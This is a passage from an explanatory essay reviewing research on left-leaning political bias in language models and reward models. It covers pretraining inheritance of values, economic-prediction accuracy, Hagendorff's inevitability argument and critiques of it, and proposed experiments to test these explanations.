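The classifier may have missed subtler cues, and some of those could be in the political statements. All 12 combinations were tested on the same statements, written by GPT-3.5, which leans left on most tests. A small Google model gave the left-leaning statements an average probability of 81.4% of being liberal, but gave the right-leaning ones only 64.5% of being conservative, so GPT-3.5 may have written less typical statements for the right. Using statements written by people from each side would avoid this problem.

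None of the controls tests whether the tilt came from the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models can inherit values from their base models. They trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same preference data, then had them score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. The base models already differed in the same way. Removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, while the generated facts in the earlier study provided only about 2,000.

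Christian and colleagues conclude that such biases come from pretraining. They mention political bias as a case whose source was unknown, but they didn't measure it. It is still plausible that models inherit a left tilt from pretraining, because Ceron and colleagues found about two and a half left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in Pythia's training text. Communications of the ACM's *Identifying Political Bias in AI* describes a similar possibility, that models already connect truth with certain political leanings and training on facts strengthens the connection.

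The experiment also lacks a comparison with reward models trained on something other than truth. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) further trained four chat models on either political or non-political text. The non-political text changed the models' Political Compass scores about as often as the political text did. Something similar could happen to reward models, so researchers should train another set to prefer, for example, shorter sentences and see whether those also lean left.

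A further test would reverse the labels and reward the false statements. If left-leaning statements then scored lower than right-leaning ones, the models would be associating the left with truth. If they still scored higher, the truth of the training statements would not be the cause.

### Accuracy on economic questions

Political statements about what should happen have no correct answers, so scores for them can't show whether a left-leaning model is simply well informed. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used questions that do have correct answers. It asked 20 models to predict the direction of effects reported in leading economics and finance journals. For example, supporters of free markets would expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while supporters of government intervention might expect employment not to fall.

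Four language models judged what the interventionist and pro-market sides would each expect, without seeing the published results. The two sides' expectations differed on 1,056 findings, and the published result matched one of them on 878. Of those 878 results, 57.7% matched the interventionist expectation. A perfectly accurate model's answers to these questions would therefore match the interventionist expectation somewhat more often than the pro-market one, which partly supports the idea that accuracy explains the tilt.

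The models were right on 70.3% of the findings that favoured intervention and 59.8% of those that favoured the market. Seventeen of the 20 models showed a gap in this direction. Lee and colleagues interpret the gap as ideological bias, but guessing could produce almost the same numbers. Suppose a model knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest, choosing the interventionist answer 57.7% of the time because that is how often it is correct. It would be right on 70.4% of the findings that favoured intervention and 59.6% of those that favoured the market.

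The direction of the errors is better evidence, because this imaginary model would err equally often in each direction. Real models' errors favoured intervention more often than the market, by about 2 per 100 errors in closed models and 7 per 100 in open ones. So accuracy can't fully explain the lean, at least in the open models, but the excess is modest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate when the evidence favoured the market. The accuracy gap also varied by subject, from 20 percentage points in healthcare to 1 in trade.

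### The argument that a left tilt is inevitable

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, makes a stronger claim. Developers commonly aim for models that are helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful model does what the user asks, an honest one gives accurate answers, and a harmless one refuses dangerous requests and avoids abusive content. Hagendorff, who works at the University of Stuttgart, argues that any model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. Helpfulness plays almost no part in his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

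1. Training a model to be harmless and honest requires moral judgements, so it can't be politically neutral.
2. In practice, "harmless" means avoiding hate speech, harassment, misinformation and exclusion. These rules express inclusion and non-discrimination, which are central to progressive ethics.
3. "Honest" usually means following the best evidence or expert consensus. Denial of climate change and of the effectiveness of vaccines is more common on the far right, so an honest model will contradict the right more often.
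4. Developers' guidelines don't tell models to honour loyalty, authority or sanctity, which conservatives value more than liberals do.
5. A model that meets these aims will therefore lean left, and correcting the lean would make it less harmless or less honest.

To support the link between these aims and the left, Hagendorff cites studies in which liberals score higher on openness, reflective thinking and tolerance of ambiguity, while conservatives prefer clear answers and established beliefs. He also cites evidence that left-wing governments spend less on the military and more on education and health, and reduce inequality. He concludes that ethical theories concerned with preventing harm will tend to favour left-wing policies. In his view, researchers who treat the left tilt as a defect are arguing against making AI safe.

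### Whose harm, and which truths

The argument that harmlessness leads to left-wing politics assumes that people agree on who needs protection. Womick, Kubin and colleagues, in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, report 12 studies suggesting that they don't. Liberals and conservatives differed in how vulnerable they considered four groups of targets: the environment, "the Othered", the powerful and the divine. Their assumptions about vulnerability usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgement better than moral foundations theory did.

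According to the University at Buffalo (2026), the studies had more than 6,000 participants. Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, says there that liberals and conservatives both want to protect the vulnerable. Liberals tend to divide people into the very vulnerable and the rest, while conservatives tend to think everyone is at fairly similar risk.

A rule against causing harm can't settle a question such as abortion until someone decides whether the fetus counts as a victim. If a developer decided this as most conservatives would, it could train a model that met its definition of harmless and expressed conservative views on abortion. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* also found that people exaggerate how much more weight liberals give to harm and fairness. Hagendorff's evidence about governments likewise depends on what counts as harm. If reducing inequality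 counts as preventing harm, redistribution is the harmless policy, but whether it counts is part of what the left and right disagree about.

Leaving loyalty and authority out of developers' guidelines is also a choice. Hagendorff acknowledges that a "right-wing alignment" might emphasize community, authority and sacredness, and that current guidelines omit such values. A left tilt is therefore likely under today's guidelines, but not inevitable.

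His point about honesty is sound where one side denies a well-established fact. A truthful model should say that human activity is warming the climate, even if that annoys more people on the right. But that fact doesn't settle whether governments should tax carbon, subsidize nuclear power or do neither, because those choices also depend on how people weigh costs, risks and freedoms. The evidence doesn't always favour the left, either. Lee and colleagues' study included 878 economic findings that matched one side's expectation, and 42.3% of them matched what supporters of free markets would expect.

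Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues as evidence that truthfulness increases left-leaning bias, and suggests this is probably because scientific consensus on climate and public health agrees with liberal positions. Fulay and colleagues' results don't support that explanation. They removed the climate examples they found, and their fact-trained models leaned only slightly left on climate and hardly leaned either way on healthcare.

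Another difficulty is that training can teach a model to present both sides. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences, political and nonpolitical, to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and to the version Meta had trained to follow instructions and human preferences. The base model often continued in a partisan voice, sometimes left-wing and sometimes right-wing. It called abortion access "a right, not a privilege" and Medicare for All "a disaster for the American people". The trained version described the abortion debate as complex and began listing arguments for and against.

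Tam judged all the trained model's political texts to be balanced, and suggests that other studies may find a left tilt because they force models to choose. Forced choice can't explain the left lean in studies of free text, and Tam's result comes from one small model from 2024. Still, Meta's training did not make this model write like an advocate for the left. When Aldahoul and colleagues made a tuned Llama 3.1 model choose between survey answers, it scored near the average strong Democrat, so a model may present both sides in free text and still favour one when it has to choose.

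### What the argument predicts

Hagendorff argues that harmless and honest models *must* lean left, so one clear exception would refute him. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be one. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that Gemini overwhelmingly offered both sides in *The Washington Post*'s test. This doesn't prove that Gemini is an exception, because the *Post* didn't measure honesty or harmlessness, and a model can mention both sides while favouring one. Gemini also offered an argument for conquering territory, which Hagendorff could reasonably call harmful.

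However, if every balanced answer on tax or immigration also counted as harmful because it gave space to conservative arguments, the claim would be true by definition and no evidence could test it. Researchers would have to define harm in advance, preferably in a way that people from both parties accept, such as helping users commit violence or fraud.

On a weaker version of the argument, more training for honesty and harmlessness will move a model further left, whatever the raters' politics. Grok and Arya partly fit this prediction, since both still leaned left in the test The Decoder describes, despite their makers' aims. But they may have learned from the same data as other chatbots, so their results don't isolate the effect of training for honesty or harmlessness.

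A better test would train several copies of one base model, each with more weight on honesty than the last, then do the same for harmlessness. Politically balanced raters would judge the answers, and other copies would get the same amount of training on something unrelated. The weaker version of the claim would fail if the copies trained hardest for honesty and harmlessness leaned no further left than the rest.

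If the argument is right, moving a left-leaning model towards the centre should also make it less honest or more harmful. Gaebler and colleagues have shown that changing the reward can move models to the right. Researchers could repeat that experiment and measure factual errors and dangerous answers at each step. If a model reached the centre with no increase in either, its left tilt would not have been necessary for honesty or safety.
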